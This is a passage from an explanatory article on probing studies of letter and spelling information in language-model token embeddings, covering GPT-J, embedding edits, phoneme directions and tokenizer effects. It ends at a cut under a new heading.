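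A further experiment tested whether a probe could tell from the GPT-J embeddings of two tokens whether one string is part of the other, as "ome" is part of "some". For each true pair, the researchers made a false one by replacing the shorter token with another of equal length that does not occur in the longer one. The probe scored 86.56. The control scored 70.03, well above 50, because some strings occur inside other tokens much more often than others. Even with random vectors, a probe can learn that a pair containing "en" is more likely to be true than one containing "emies". The embeddings added about 17 points, far less than the 45 they added in the main test.

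### Easy and hard letters

In GPT-J, rare letters were the easiest to detect, with j, q, w, x and z all scoring above 93. The vowels a, e, o and u were the hardest, at 83 to 86. The balanced test sets make rare letters look easier to detect than they would be in practice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tokens contain a z, and the probe is right for 93% of the tokens with a z and 93% of those without. It finds about 19 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags about 69 of the other 980, so only around one in five flagged tokens has a z.

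Some of the most confident answers suggest that the probes use information about word endings. The four tokens that the y probe rated highest were "lly", " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically". Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that about 12% of American English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. In a separate experiment, they found that grammatical information such as part of speech predicts letters much worse than the full embeddings do.

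Recall fell slightly the later a letter came in the token. It was 95.2% for the first letter and 94.5% for the second, then kept falling by about one percentage point per position, but was still above chance ten or more letters in. The first letter did not stand out, which suggests that GPT-J did not learn its letters mainly from alphabetical word lists.

If anything, the probes did slightly better on rare tokens than on common ones, which counts against the idea that models know only the spellings of very frequent words. The probes also did better on short tokens than on long ones, perhaps because a vector for "be" has only two letters to represent.

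### Checking the headline scores

In a footnote to *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) argue that the scores in the original table are not averages over the alphabet. They read the original figure, which plots a score for each letter, as showing that the table's values for GPT-J, GPT-2 and uncased BERT are the scores for the letter z alone.

Kaushal and Mahowald's text describes the table as an average over all 26 letters, but their own breakdown contradicts this, at least for GPT-J. Four vowels score no more than 86. MW and JB, in *Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, independently read the scores in the figure as ranging from about 0.83 to 0.94. Even if those four vowels all scored 86 and every other letter scored 94, the average would be

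(4 × 86 + 22 × 94) / 26 = 92.8

which is still below the reported 93.70. The real average must be lower, because the text names only five letters that score above 93. The table and the per-letter scores therefore can't both be right as described.

Only the figure supports the claim that the table shows z in particular. A score of 93.70 would fit z, but it would fit j, q, w or x just as well, and the text gives no scores by letter for GPT-2 or BERT.

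Sato and Sasano's measurements support a lower average. When they sampled tokens in the original way, without regard to length, GPT-J's accuracy was 88.0%, about what we would expect from the range of per-letter scores. The two numbers are not strictly comparable. Sato and Sasano report accuracy rather than F1, and they pool answers for all letters, so common letters, which have larger test sets and are harder to detect, count for more. They also trained their probes for three passes over the data instead of five. They don't mention keeping lemmas together, but not doing so would tend to raise their scores.

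### How length can pass for spelling

Their other objection is that the original experiment did not account for token length. To see how much length alone can give away, suppose each letter of a token has a 10% chance of being an e, independently of the others. The chance that a token of *n* letters contains at least one e is then

P(*n*) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

For a 3-letter token this is 1 − 0.729, or 27%. For a 10-letter token it is 1 − 0.349, or 65%.

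In a vocabulary with 1,000 tokens of each length, about 922 tokens would contain an e, 651 of them long, and 1,078 would not, 729 of them short. To balance the classes, a researcher keeps all 922 tokens with an e and draws 922 of the others at random, about 623 of them short. A probe that uses only length, answering "yes" to every long token and "no" to every short one, gets about 651 + 623 of the 1,844 answers right, an accuracy of 69%.

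Embeddings carry indirect information about word length. Short words are often frequent function words such as "the", while long words are more often rare content words, and the two kinds appear in different contexts. Random vectors carry no such information, so the control in the original experiment couldn't reveal the problem. It rules out a probe that succeeds without any information from the embeddings, but not one that succeeds by using information about length rather than letters.

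Matching the lengths solves this. In the example, the researcher would pair the 271 short tokens that have an e with 271 short tokens that don't, and do the same with 349 long tokens of each kind. Length then doesn't help predict the answer, so the length-only probe drops to 50%. Sato and Sasano matched the length distributions this way for each letter and retrained the probes.

| Model | F1 reported by Kaushal and Mahowald | Accuracy, lengths unmatched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
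|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.70 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 84.25 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT, uncased | 77.48 | 69.1% | 67.1% |

Matching lowered the scores by two to four points, or by 10% to 13% of each model's margin over guessing. The effect is small partly because real tokens differ less in length than those in the example. A probe that already detects the letter also gains little from knowing the length, so the drop doesn't show how well a probe could score from length alone.

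Length is also unlikely to explain why rare letters score best. The length-only probe in the example gets 69% with a 10% chance per letter, but only 64% with a 1% chance. Length therefore helps more with common letters, yet the vowels score lowest.

The nearly flat recall across positions may partly reflect token length. A letter in tenth place can occur only in a token of at least ten letters, so a probe that tends to answer "yes" for long tokens will get it right whether or not the vector reveals that letter. Testing which letter is at a given position reduces this problem. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports such a test on newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, with over 80% accuracy for the first letter and a steady decline after it.

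Short tokens remain easier even when lengths are matched. In a small GPT-style model that Sato and Sasano trained to study where letter information comes from, accuracy fell from 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters to 62.3% for tokens of seven or more. The substring test largely avoids the length problem, because Kaushal and Mahowald made each false pair by replacing the shorter token of a true pair with another of the same length. They could have controlled the main test similarly. The results for Cyrillic, Devanagari and Arabic have no length-matched version yet, since Sato and Sasano tested only English.

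### Letters without a full spelling

The probes scored 84% on tokens held out from training, so GPT-J's embeddings clearly hold information about letters beyond token length. But a full list of a token's letters would take 26 correct answers. If each probe were right 84% of the time and the errors were independent, all 26 would be right for only about 1% of tokens. Even 26 correct answers would not give the order of the letters or show which ones occur twice.

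The finding also holds in newer models. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 open models for a word's first, last and most frequent letter. In every model, the probes beat a baseline that included word length. About 70% of the signal was already in the token embedding.

None of these probes tests whether a model uses the information. MW and JB gave GPT-J two worked examples and then asked it whether a token contains a certain letter. It did little better than guessing and tended to answer yes, even when asked whether " peace" contains a "g". Yet it could often spell the same tokens when allowed to produce one letter at a time. Its failure on the yes-or-no question therefore doesn't show that it doesn't use the letter information in its embeddings.

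## First-letter directions in GPT-J and what happens when they are changed

*Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* (2023) is an early study that intervened on letter information, by changing token embeddings along directions that probes had found. It is by Joseph Bloom and Matthew Watkins, one of the two researchers who found " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-J's yes-or-no answers about letters were too unreliable to show whether a change to an embedding matters, so they switched to an easier question, the token's first letter.

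The prompt gives the first letters of " heaven" and " same" as examples, then presents the token being tested and stops where its first letter should come next. GPT-J completes the prompt with a single token. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the edited embedding.

### One direction per letter

MW and JB repeated Kaushal and Mahowald's test with linear probes, which scored almost as well as the nonlinear ones. They then trained 26 linear probes, one for each first letter, ignoring capitalization and leading spaces, and these scored better. Each probe's 4,096 weights form a vector in embedding space.

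Separate yes-or-no probes can assign a token two first letters or none. To get a single answer, the researchers chose the letter whose probe vector had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. This rule gives the correct first letter for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens that consist of English letters. GPT-J itself was correct for 96.7% of a sample of over 20,000 tokens. Always answering "s", the most common first letter, would be correct for 9.1%. The rule and the model mostly fail on different tokens.

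The similarities behind this result are small. A typical embedding points very slightly towards the vector for its own first letter and very slightly away from the other 25. The separation is clearer for some letters than for others. When MW and JB ranked all tokens by their similarity to the s vector, the first 2,132 all began with s, which is about half of the 4,266 tokens that begin with that letter. The same count was 190 of 200 for q, but only 165 of 2,929 for i. When the letter vectors are ranked by their similarity to a single token, those for its later letters often rank high too, so the first-letter vectors seem to carry some information about letters in other positions.

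### Scores without held-out tokens

MW and JB computed their scores over the whole set of tokens and don't describe a held-out set. They acknowledge concerns about overfitting but set them aside because they wanted to know whether GPT-J uses these directions, not whether the probes work on new data. The 98.7% therefore measures how well 26 directions can separate the tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary by first letter, and doesn't show that the first letter can be recovered for held-out tokens.

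The gap matters most for rare letters. Only 78 tokens begin with x. Suppose someone labelled 78 tokens "x" at random, and the embeddings were random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The sum of the 78 labelled vectors gives a direction *w*. Each labelled token has a dot product with *w* of about 1, because the token itself is part of the sum, plus random noise with a standard deviation of √77/√4,096, or 0.14. All other tokens have only the noise. With a cutoff at 0.6, the direction would misclassify on average fewer than one of the 46,893 tokens, even though the labels are random.

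The same method barely works for s, because the noise from 4,266 vectors has a standard deviation of 1.02, as large as the signal. A trained probe can fit more than a simple sum can, so the scores for common letters could be inflated too, though probably less. Weak evidence of this comes from the letter-presence test, where the linear probes beat Kaushal and Mahowald's nonlinear ones on j, q, x and z, the four least frequent letters. MW and JB suspect overfitting there, since a nonlinear probe should normally do at least as well as a linear one.

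We don't know how far the 98.7% would fall on held-out tokens, but it would probably stay well above guessing. Kaushal and Mahowald did test their probes on held-out tokens, and the probes recovered the first letter of GPT-J's tokens no less accurately than any other letter.

### Pushing an embedding away from its letter

To remove the first letter from an embedding, the researchers used the erasure formula from the first section, but with an adjustable strength *k*:

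*x*′ = *x* − *k* ((*w* · *x*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

With *k* = 1 this erases the part along the probe vector *w*, and larger values push the embedding past zero to the opposite side. For *x* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), the part along *w* is (3, 0), and the edit has these effects:

| *k* | Edited vector | Cosine similarity to *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | −0.6 |
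| 5 | (−12, 4) | −0.95 |

At *k* = 2 the vector is a mirror image of the original and has the same length. As *k* rises above 2, the vector grows longer and the part along *w* increasingly dominates, since the second value is 4 for every *k*.

MW and JB inserted edited embeddings into the prompt for about 1,050 randomly chosen tokens, using the probe for each token's true first letter. They also applied the cosine rule to edited embeddings of all 46,893 tokens.

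| *k* | Cosine rule wrong | GPT-J wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 25.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 25.2% |

Erasing the direction at *k* = 1 hardly affects the model, which still gives the right letter for 94.5% of tokens. The edit adds only about two percentage points of error, since the model is wrong for about 3.3% of unedited tokens. At *k* = 2, a quarter of the answers are wrong. At *k* = 5, the cosine rule is right for just 0.5% of tokens, less than the 4% expected from guessing, but many tokens need a larger *k* before GPT-J's answer changes. For " administration" it changed from A to D at *k* = 11, and for " car" from C to R at *k* = 17. For " contact" it was still C at *k* = 29, the largest value tested.

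At *k* = 2, 91% of the wrong answers are another letter of the same token. A seven-letter token has at most six other letters, so picking one of the 25 wrong letters at random would match one of them at most 24% of the time. As *k* increased, the first wrong answer for each token was its second letter in 41.7% of cases, the third in 24.3%, the fourth in 10.7% and the fifth in 5.4%. In 13.7% of cases, it was a letter that doesn't occur in the token.

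This pattern fits an explanation in which several letters of the token are candidates for the answer. The first letter is normally the strongest candidate, but the edit weakens it, so the model often answers with the second. The pattern is hard to explain if the edit merely damages the embedding. The cosine rule makes similar mistakes, but less consistently. After the *k* = 2 edit, 56% of its wrong answers are letters of the token, compared with 91% of the model's.

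### Why the first letter survives

Even after the *k* = 1 edit, GPT-J may still get the first letter from the probe direction. Embeddings of tokens that begin with other letters usually have a slightly negative value along that direction, so a token at zero still stands out. This is why the cosine rule also still gives the right letter for 74.4% of tokens after the edit. For " Meg", the similarity to the m vector drops to zero, but the other 25 similarities are negative, so m remains the highest.

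A small example shows the two effects separately. Suppose tokens that begin with p have the vector (3, 1) and all others have (−1, −1). A probe can tell them apart with the direction (1, 0) alone. After the *k* = 1 edit, a p token is at (0, 1). Its first value is still higher than the other tokens' first value, and its second value hasn't changed. After the *k* = 2 edit, it is at (−3, 1). The first value is now evidence against p, and only the second still identifies the token as p. A model that continues to answer "p" must be using the second value.

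GPT-J's results at *k* = 2 are of this kind. The cosine rule is right for only 2.5% of tokens and the model for 74.8%, so for at least 72% of tokens the model gives the right letter even though another letter's vector is now closer. On average, the model's answer changes at a value of *k* about four times as large as the one at which the rule fails. MW and JB take the similar error patterns to mean that the 26 directions are a major factor in how GPT-J finds first letters, but that it must use other mechanisms too. The clearest case is " contact", whose embedding at *k* = 29 points strongly away from the c vector.

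They don't identify these other mechanisms. The letter may also be encoded along directions that the probe didn't use, because one direction was enough to separate the tokens. Or the layers may recognize the whole token from the remaining 4,095 dimensions of its embedding and then retrieve its spelling. The edits can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Adding a different letter

The opposite experiment adds the vector for a wrong letter to an embedding and leaves the rest alone:

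*x*′ = *x* + *c* *w*(new letter)

MW and JB took 100 random tokens and tried three random letters on each. With *c* = 0.005, GPT-J named the added letter as the first letter in 94% of the 300 trials. In the 18 failures it gave the original letter, and all but two involved q, x, y or z. These letters have the shortest probe vectors. The vector for x has length 87, compared with an average of 121, so multiplying by the same *c* produced a smaller change for x. When the researchers rescaled the vectors to equal length, the success rate rose to 98%.

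The addition test is stronger evidence than the removal experiment that GPT-J uses the directions. MW and JB report no control with random directions for the letter task, so it isn't certain how many of the wrong answers after removal are due to the choice of direction and how many to the size of the change. If the second letter is usually GPT-J's second most likely answer, even a change in a random direction might sometimes make it the top answer. This is a particular concern for tokens such as " losing", whose answer changed only at *k* = 17, and then to C, which isn't in the word. In the addition test, MW and JB chose the expected answer in advance, and adding different letters' directions to the same token gave different answers. For example, adding the directions for D, W and L in turn to "bit" made GPT-J answer D, W and L. There is no reason to expect a random direction to produce the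 chosen letter.

But the added vectors are large, with a length of 0.61 after rescaling, compared with about 2 for GPT-J's embeddings. An embedding with no similarity to the new letter's vector would end up with a cosine similarity of about 0.29 to it. Adding a vector half as long would give a similarity of about 0.15. That is probably still more than most real tokens have to the vector for their own first letter, but at that strength the answer almost never changed. The experiment shows that GPT-J responds to these directions when the signal is strong. The best indication of how much it relies on them at their natural strength is the *k* = 1 edit, which removes exactly the component already in the embedding and lowered the score by only two points.

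### The definition test and the embedding cloud

An edit could also change the answer by making the token unrecognizable. To test this, the researchers had GPT-J complete "A typical definition of" followed by the edited token, at increasing values of *k*. For " hatred", the edit changed GPT-J's answer for the first letter from H to A at *k* = 2, but GPT-J still defined the token as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" at *k* = 10. The definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred") at *k* = 20, and at *k* = 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

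| Token | Wrong first letter from | Definition intact up to | Unrelated definition from |
|---|---|---|---|
| " hatred" | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 40 |
| " Missile" | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 30 |
| "Growing" | *k* = 8 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 80 |
| "write" | *k* = 14 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 40 |

MW and JB report that the meaning outlasted the first letter in almost all of the 189 words they tested. They selected only whole English words whose first letter GPT-J knew and for which the edit had produced the second letter as the first wrong answer, so the sample was not random. It excludes words like " contact", which never changed, and words for which the edit produced an unrelated letter. The test shows that one can often change the first letter without losing the meaning, but not how often this would work for ordinary tokens. For "Growing" and "write", the margin between losing the first letter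 and losing the meaning is fairly narrow.

Very large edits produced the same few definitions for unrelated words, such as members of groups, small round objects and making holes in things. Pushing an embedding far enough in any random direction had the same effect, so these definitions are unrelated to letters. They seem to depend mainly on the distance from the centroid of the embeddings.

Most of GPT-J's tokens are at a distance between 0.9 and 1.1 from this point. The average distance is 1.003, and the largest is 1.309. The distances are similar mostly because there are so many dimensions. If each of the 4,096 values varied independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1/64, the expected squared distance would be 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. Large and small deviations would largely cancel out, so almost all distances would be within a few hundredths of 1. The real distances vary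 more than that, but one would expect the tokens to form a hollow shell even without training.

A random push is nearly at a right angle to the token's own offset from the centroid, so a push of length *d* moves a token from a distance of 1 to about √(1 + *d*²). Treating the letter vectors in the same way shows how far the addition experiment moved the tokens:

| Length of added letter vector | Approximate distance afterwards | Added letter named | Definitions |
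|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.04 | almost never | mostly accurate |
| 0.61 | 1.17 | 98% | some drift |
| 1.21 | 1.57 | nearly always | often unrelated |

MW and JB measured distances of about 1.5 to 1.7 for the longest vectors, which agrees with the estimate. Only the middle setting reliably changes the letter while keeping the token within the range of real embeddings. Even there the meaning is sometimes distorted, so the letter and the meaning are only partly separable. With V added, for example, GPT-J defined "artisan" as someone who lives in a rural area and works in the fields.

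### Definitions from empty space

A follow-up post, *Mapping the semantic void*, studies the generic definitions. It samples points in GPT-J's embedding space that belong to no token, 100 at each of 112 distances from the centroid, and has the model define them. At the centroid, the definition is "a person who is not a member of a group". Near a distance of 1, where the real tokens are, the definitions of random points are still mostly about group membership, along with power and states of being. Definitions about animals appear at around 1.2 and plants at 2.4. Small things become a common subject between 2 and 200, and beyond 500 nearly all the definitions again describe a person who belongs to a group. The post suggests that these layers could be a crude set of basic categories that GPT-J learned.

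The post originally described the tokens as lying where two shells meet, one around the origin and one around the centroid. Readers pointed out in the comments that in high dimensions a single round cloud of random points looks like a shell from any reference point, and the post now includes a correction. The centroid's position remains unexplained. It is 1.72 from the origin, whereas the average of 50,257 unrelated random vectors would be close to zero.

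Another objection is that layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so the layer's computation doesn't depend directly on the vector's distance from the origin. After rescaling, a very long vector differs from a moderately long one mainly in direction. A map by distance may therefore reflect how the model processes unusual inputs more than it reflects stored concepts.

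The best reason to doubt the ontology is that GPT-J also answers that it is a person who is a member of a group when the quotation marks in a similar definition prompt are empty and no vector has been edited. This looks like a default answer for when there is no recognizable word to define. The default also depends on the prompt's wording: when the prompt begins "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the points closest to the centroid yield "to be" or "to become" instead. Many glitch tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", also get the group definition, as one would expect if their barely trained embeddings contain almost no information.

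In the letter experiments, a generic definition suggests that an edit was too large. If GPT-J defines a token as a member of a group and also gets its first letter wrong, the wrong letter isn't evidence about how the model uses the letter direction.

### Newer models and directions for sound

No one appears to have published the same edits on a newer model. The closest results come from probes. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* finds that token embeddings don't fully encode a token's letters, that much of the reconstruction happens in later layers, and that models handle the first letter differently from the rest. A usable direction for the first letter is therefore only weak evidence that equally usable directions exist for the fourth or fifth. Linear probes have also given conflicting results in newer models.

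MW and JB proposed looking for directions that encode sound, because GPT-3's misspellings, such as "INDEAD" and "NICKSON", often sound right. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) found such directions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes (distinct sounds) occur in a single-token word. It predicted the correct phonemes for about 96% of words, compared with 42% for the same probe trained on random embeddings.

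The 42% baseline is surprisingly high. A random vector contains no information about a new word, so a probe could hardly guess all of the word's phonemes that often. Either the score gives credit for partly correct answers, or the probe was tested on words from its training set. The description of the experiment doesn't mention held-out words. The 54-point gap indicates that phonemes are much easier to extract from the real embeddings than from random ones, but as with the first-letter probes, it doesn't cleanly measure how well they can be recovered for new tokens.

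The researchers then edited the embedding of a word in a prompt that asks for rhymes. They subtracted the direction for the word's vowel and added the direction for another:

*x*′ = *x* + *c* (*w*(new vowel) − *w*(old vowel))

For "leet", McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the vowel of "feet" with the vowel of "bet". As *c* increased, the model's predictions shifted from words with the old vowel to words with the new one. They write that this tends to happen in general, but "leet" is the only example they show in detail, and they give no success rate to compare with the 94% for first letters.

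Unlike the GPT-J study, their study identifies a part of the model that uses the information, an attention head in layer 12. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as one asking for rhymes with "clean" (the model answered "keen") and one with "track" ("back"), and swapped the output of one component at a time between the two runs. Swapping this head's output shifted the prediction by 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The next most influential component shifted it by 0.19, and the average shift was 0.002.

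This head copies information from the word to be rhymed to the position where the model writes its answer. When McLaughlin and colleagues translated the head's output into tokens, they got pieces of text that sounded like the word, some in other scripts. The pieces for "plush" included the Arabic letter for "sh", and those for "clean" included a Hindi syllable pronounced "een". These share no letters with the English words, so the head must carry something closer to sound than to spelling.

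As with the first letter in GPT-J, the model has more than one way to access the information. Disabling this head together with two similar ones stopped the model from producing a rhyme as a single token. Instead, it wrote a first letter and then the rest of the word, such as "l" and "ush" as a rhyme for "plush", and the results didn't always rhyme. Leaving any one of the three heads active restored the original ability.

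Sound and spelling overlap so much in English that the first-letter directions in GPT-J could partly be directions for initial sounds. Comparing words that share a first letter but not an initial sound, such as "city" and "cat", or a sound but not a letter, such as "cat" and "kite", could separate the two. MW and JB didn't make this comparison. A natural place to start would be their finding that GPT-J names the letter C correctly for " contact" even after an extreme push away from the c vector, because the sound alone would not distinguish C from K.

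## Where the letter information comes from

A model's training text only occasionally spells words out, so most of the letter information in its embeddings probably comes from indirect clues. Kaushal and Mahowald tested two possible sources, grammar (such as the link between adverbs and the letter y) and variation in how the tokenizer splits a word.

### Grammar and varied splits

To test whether grammar could explain the letter information, Kaushal and Mahowald labelled each token with its part of speech and, for names, a type such as person or place. They trained the letter probes on these labels instead of on embeddings. One set of labels came from spaCy, a language-processing library, and another from a small network they trained to predict labels from GPT-J's token embeddings. As a control, they assigned labels at random.

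| Source of the labels | Average F1 | s | y | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 52.3 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 43.8 |
| Tagger based on GPT-J | 61.2 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 53.5 |
| Random labels | 49.7 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.3 |

The labels help most with letters that mark word forms, such as the s of plurals and the y of adverbs, and are nearly useless for q. Probes on GPT-J's full embeddings scored at least 83 for every letter, so grammatical categories account for only a small part of the information.

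Neither tagger isolates grammar perfectly. SpaCy is designed for whole words but often has to label fragments, so 52.3 is probably too low. The GPT-J tagger passes on a probability for every label instead of a single label. These probabilities can differ slightly between two nouns, and the differences may carry spelling information unrelated to grammar, so 61.2 may be too high.

The tokenizer explanation starts from the different ways a tokenizer can split a word and its variants. GPT-J's tokenizer stores " dictionary" as one token, but splits "dictionary" without the space into d·ictionary, " dictionaries" into " diction"·aries and the misspelling "dicionary" into d·icion·ary. A model could learn separately how these sequences relate to each other, but a model that knows the spelling could also handle a split it has never seen. Kaushal and Mahowald looked up 466 common long words in a sixth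 of GPT-J's training text and found an average of about 214 different splits per word. Most of these come from misspellings, and correct spellings, with any capitalization and with or without a leading space, produce about 18.

They then deliberately varied the splits in the training text for CBOW, a version of word2vec that learns token vectors by predicting each token from its neighbours. They replaced the normal split of a chosen share of the words with a random split into two valid tokens. For example, "schematics" is normally sche·mat·ics but could become schema·tics or schematic·s.

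| Training text split into | Words split at random | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's tokens | 0% | 63.2 |
| GPT-J's tokens | 5% | 66.0 |
| GPT-J's tokens | 10% | 65.6 |
| GPT-J's tokens | 20% | 64.2 |
| GPT-J's tokens | 50% | 62.3 |

A small amount of random splitting raises the score by almost three points, while splitting half the words at random lowers it. Kaushal and Mahowald suspect that so much variation left too few examples of each token in their fairly small corpus. They report that the differences held across random seeds and data splits, though the gains are modest. CBOW is much simpler than GPT-J, and these probes did not control for token length. The experiment therefore shows that varied splitting can add letter information, but not how much it adds in a large model.

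### Training on altered text

Sato and Sasano trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed possible sources of letter information. Their main model was nanoGPT, a small 12-layer GPT-style model trained on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. When they trained it on unaltered text, their length-matched probes reached 66.7%, compared with 84.0% for GPT-J.

They altered the text in two ways. One, word substitution, gives each unit of the vocabulary its own random string and uses that string every time. Their example sentence, "she dreams she is dreaming", becomes "wij gkaswd wij da qwmmfans", with "wij" for both occurrences of "she". This preserves the grammar and the contexts of each word, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look related, and spelling no longer has any connection to meaning.

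Character scrambling replaces every letter in the text with a new random letter. The same sentence becomes "xwe kmdawa dmj ie dkjrumez", where "she" is "xwe" the first time and "dmj" the second. Only spaces, word lengths and capitalization stay the same.

Sato and Sasano trained a model on each version, once with BPE and once with whole words as tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the probes' accuracy was as follows.

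| Tokens | Original text | Words substituted | Letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The whole-word model's tokens are never pieces of words, so its 61.2% on the original text must come from links between a word's spelling and the contexts it appears in, including any passages that spell the word out. For this model, substitution only renames the tokens with scrambled letters, which breaks these links. The model can learn the same vectors as before, but they no longer predict the letters in the new names. Its 50.0% after substitution confirms this and shows that the probes don't find letters where there is no information.

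BPE reached 58.2% on scrambled text. Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%, because the text has no meaning, grammar or spelling rules left. The information must therefore come from the tokenizer. The same effect presumably explains why BPE stays above 50% on substituted text. Sato and Sasano don't discuss why the effect is weaker there. It may be because a word with a fixed string is always split the same way, so the model's input is less varied than with scrambled text.

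Context puts the whole-word model 11.2 points above guessing, and the tokenizer adds 8.2 points on scrambled text. These gains sum to 19.4 points, but BPE on the original text is only 16.7 points above guessing. The two sources may overlap. The probes also test different vocabularies, since the BPE vocabulary contains fragments and the whole-word vocabulary does not.

### How merge rules leak letters

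BPE applies its merge rules in order of priority, so the place where a word splits depends on its letters. Sato and Sasano give the example of " abcd", with a leading space. Suppose the tokenizer first joins the space to the a. What happens next depends on whether b+c or c+d has the higher priority:

| Step | b+c has priority | c+d has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Join the space to a | " a"·b·c·d | " a"·b·c·d |
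| Apply the rule with priority | " a"·bc·d | " a"·b·cd |
| Apply the next possible rule | " a"·bcd | " ab"·cd |

The letters are the same in both columns, but the tokens are different. In scrambled text, every pair of letters is about equally common before tokenization. Afterwards, a pair with a high-priority rule tends to be inside a token, and a pair with a low-priority rule is more often split between two tokens. If b+c has a high priority, tokens that end in b are seldom followed by tokens that begin with c. The probabilities of the next token are therefore similar after all tokens that end in b, whatever their other letters are. A model that predicts the next token has to learn these patterns, and a probe can then use them to detect the b. Sato and Sasano counted the letter pairs at token boundaries in their scrambled text and found that pairs with lower-priority rules occurred there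 more often.

To rule out other explanations, they built a tokenizer by hand. Its vocabulary consists of every string of one, two or three lower-case letters, with and without a leading space:

2 × (26 + 26² + 26³) = 36,556

The merge rules build short strings before longer ones, in a random order within each length. A model trained on scrambled text with this tokenizer reached 62.4% accuracy. The researchers then replaced each token with a random token of the same length, keeping any leading space, and trained the model again, and accuracy fell to 50.1%. This replacement preserves the vocabulary, the token lengths and the spaces, and destroys only the patterns in how tokens follow each other, so the letter information must come from those patterns.

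The accuracy also depends on where the letter is in the token:

| Position of the letter | Token with a leading space | Token without a leading space |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49.8% | 73.8% |
| Second | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Third | 90.6% | 72.5% |

The paper's text contradicts these numbers, because it describes accuracy for the first and second letters as high in tokens *with* a leading space. This is almost certainly a mistake for "without", since the example that follows is about letters at the start of a later token, which has no leading space. The 49.8% also follows from the tokenizer's design. The tokenizer always joins a space to the next letter before any two letters can merge, so the first letter of a word never affects how the rest of the word splits, and in scrambled text nothing else could reveal that letter. The third letter is at the boundary with the next token, where the competition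 between merge rules matters most.

### Spelling constraints within words

English also restricts which letters can occur together in a word, a regularity that scrambled text lacks. For example, "ck" hardly ever begins a word, and "tch" usually follows a short vowel, as in "catch". When a word is split into several tokens, each piece limits what the next can be.

Sato and Sasano measured this effect with a tokenizer that has no merge rules and cuts every word into pieces of three letters, so " enterprise" becomes " ent"·erp·ris·e. They trained a model on the original text with this tokenizer and compared it with a BPE model, testing only tokens of up to three letters.

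| Tokenizer | Pieces at the start of a word | Later pieces | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-letter pieces | 50.1% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| BPE | 75.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% |

They attribute the 30-point gap between initial and later pieces to spelling constraints, since only later pieces follow another part of the same word. They attribute BPE's 25-point advantage at the start of words to merge rules.

The 80.3% is strong evidence that models can learn about letters from neighbouring pieces, but the 50.1% is strangely low, because spelling also limits what can follow a piece. After " str" the next piece almost always begins with a vowel, and a model that predicts the next piece has to learn this. The initial pieces also include complete short words such as " cat", and the whole-word model did learn something about the letters of its words from context. The 50.1% may be low partly because " the" is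 also the first piece of "there", "theory" and "thermal", so its contexts are a mixture. BPE keeps many such words whole, so the two tokenizers differ in more than their merge rules, and the 25 points don't cleanly measure what merge rules contribute.

### Sound symbolism and word endings

The remaining information comes from links between spelling and meaning or grammar. One such link is sound symbolism, in which words that sound alike have related meanings, although linguists usually treat the form of a word as arbitrary. Sato and Sasano mention "slip", "slide" and "slope", and "grab", "grasp" and "grip". Kaushal and Mahowald give "flap", "flutter" and "flicker", which all describe movement. If such words have similar vectors, a probe trained to detect the l in "slip" may predict the l in "slide" from the meaning alone.

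To test this, Sato and Sasano returned to the whole-word model. For each letter, they grouped the words by the letter before it and never put the same group in both the training and test sets. A probe for l might train on words with "sl" and be tested on words with "fl". Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. Grouping by the following letter instead lowered it to 57.8%.

These drops may have causes other than sound symbolism. For example, grouping by the letter before y puts "quickly" and "slowly" in the same group, and these words have similar vectors because they are adverbs. The test shows that shared letter pairs help the probe, but not how much of that help comes from sound.

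Another experiment removed word endings from the training text. Reducing words to their dictionary forms, so that "cats" becomes "cat" and "walked" becomes "walk", lowered accuracy to 58.2%, from 61.2% for the whole-word model. Stemming, which also strips endings such as "-ly", "-ful" and "-tion", lowered it to 57.3%. The whole-word model is probably the right baseline, because the introduction to these experiments describes them as using no subword splitting. However, the paper also mentions training a BPE tokenizer for this experiment. If the models without endings used BPE, the baseline should be 66.7%, and the drops would be 8.5 and 9.4 points instead of 3.0 and 3.9.

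Earlier work also suggests that meaningful parts of words are a source of letter information. *Beyond the Spelling Miracle* (2025) tested whether models of various sizes can identify the substrings of a word. According to Sato and Sasano's summary, the models had more information about prefixes, suffixes and stems than about meaningless strings.

None of these controls removes more than about a third of the whole-word model's 11.2-point margin. Their effects can't be added together, because an ending like "-ly" is also a shared letter pair. Much of what the model learns about letters from context is still unexplained. Some of it could come from word origins, since words borrowed from the same language often have similar spellings and belong to similar subjects.

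### How far the findings reach

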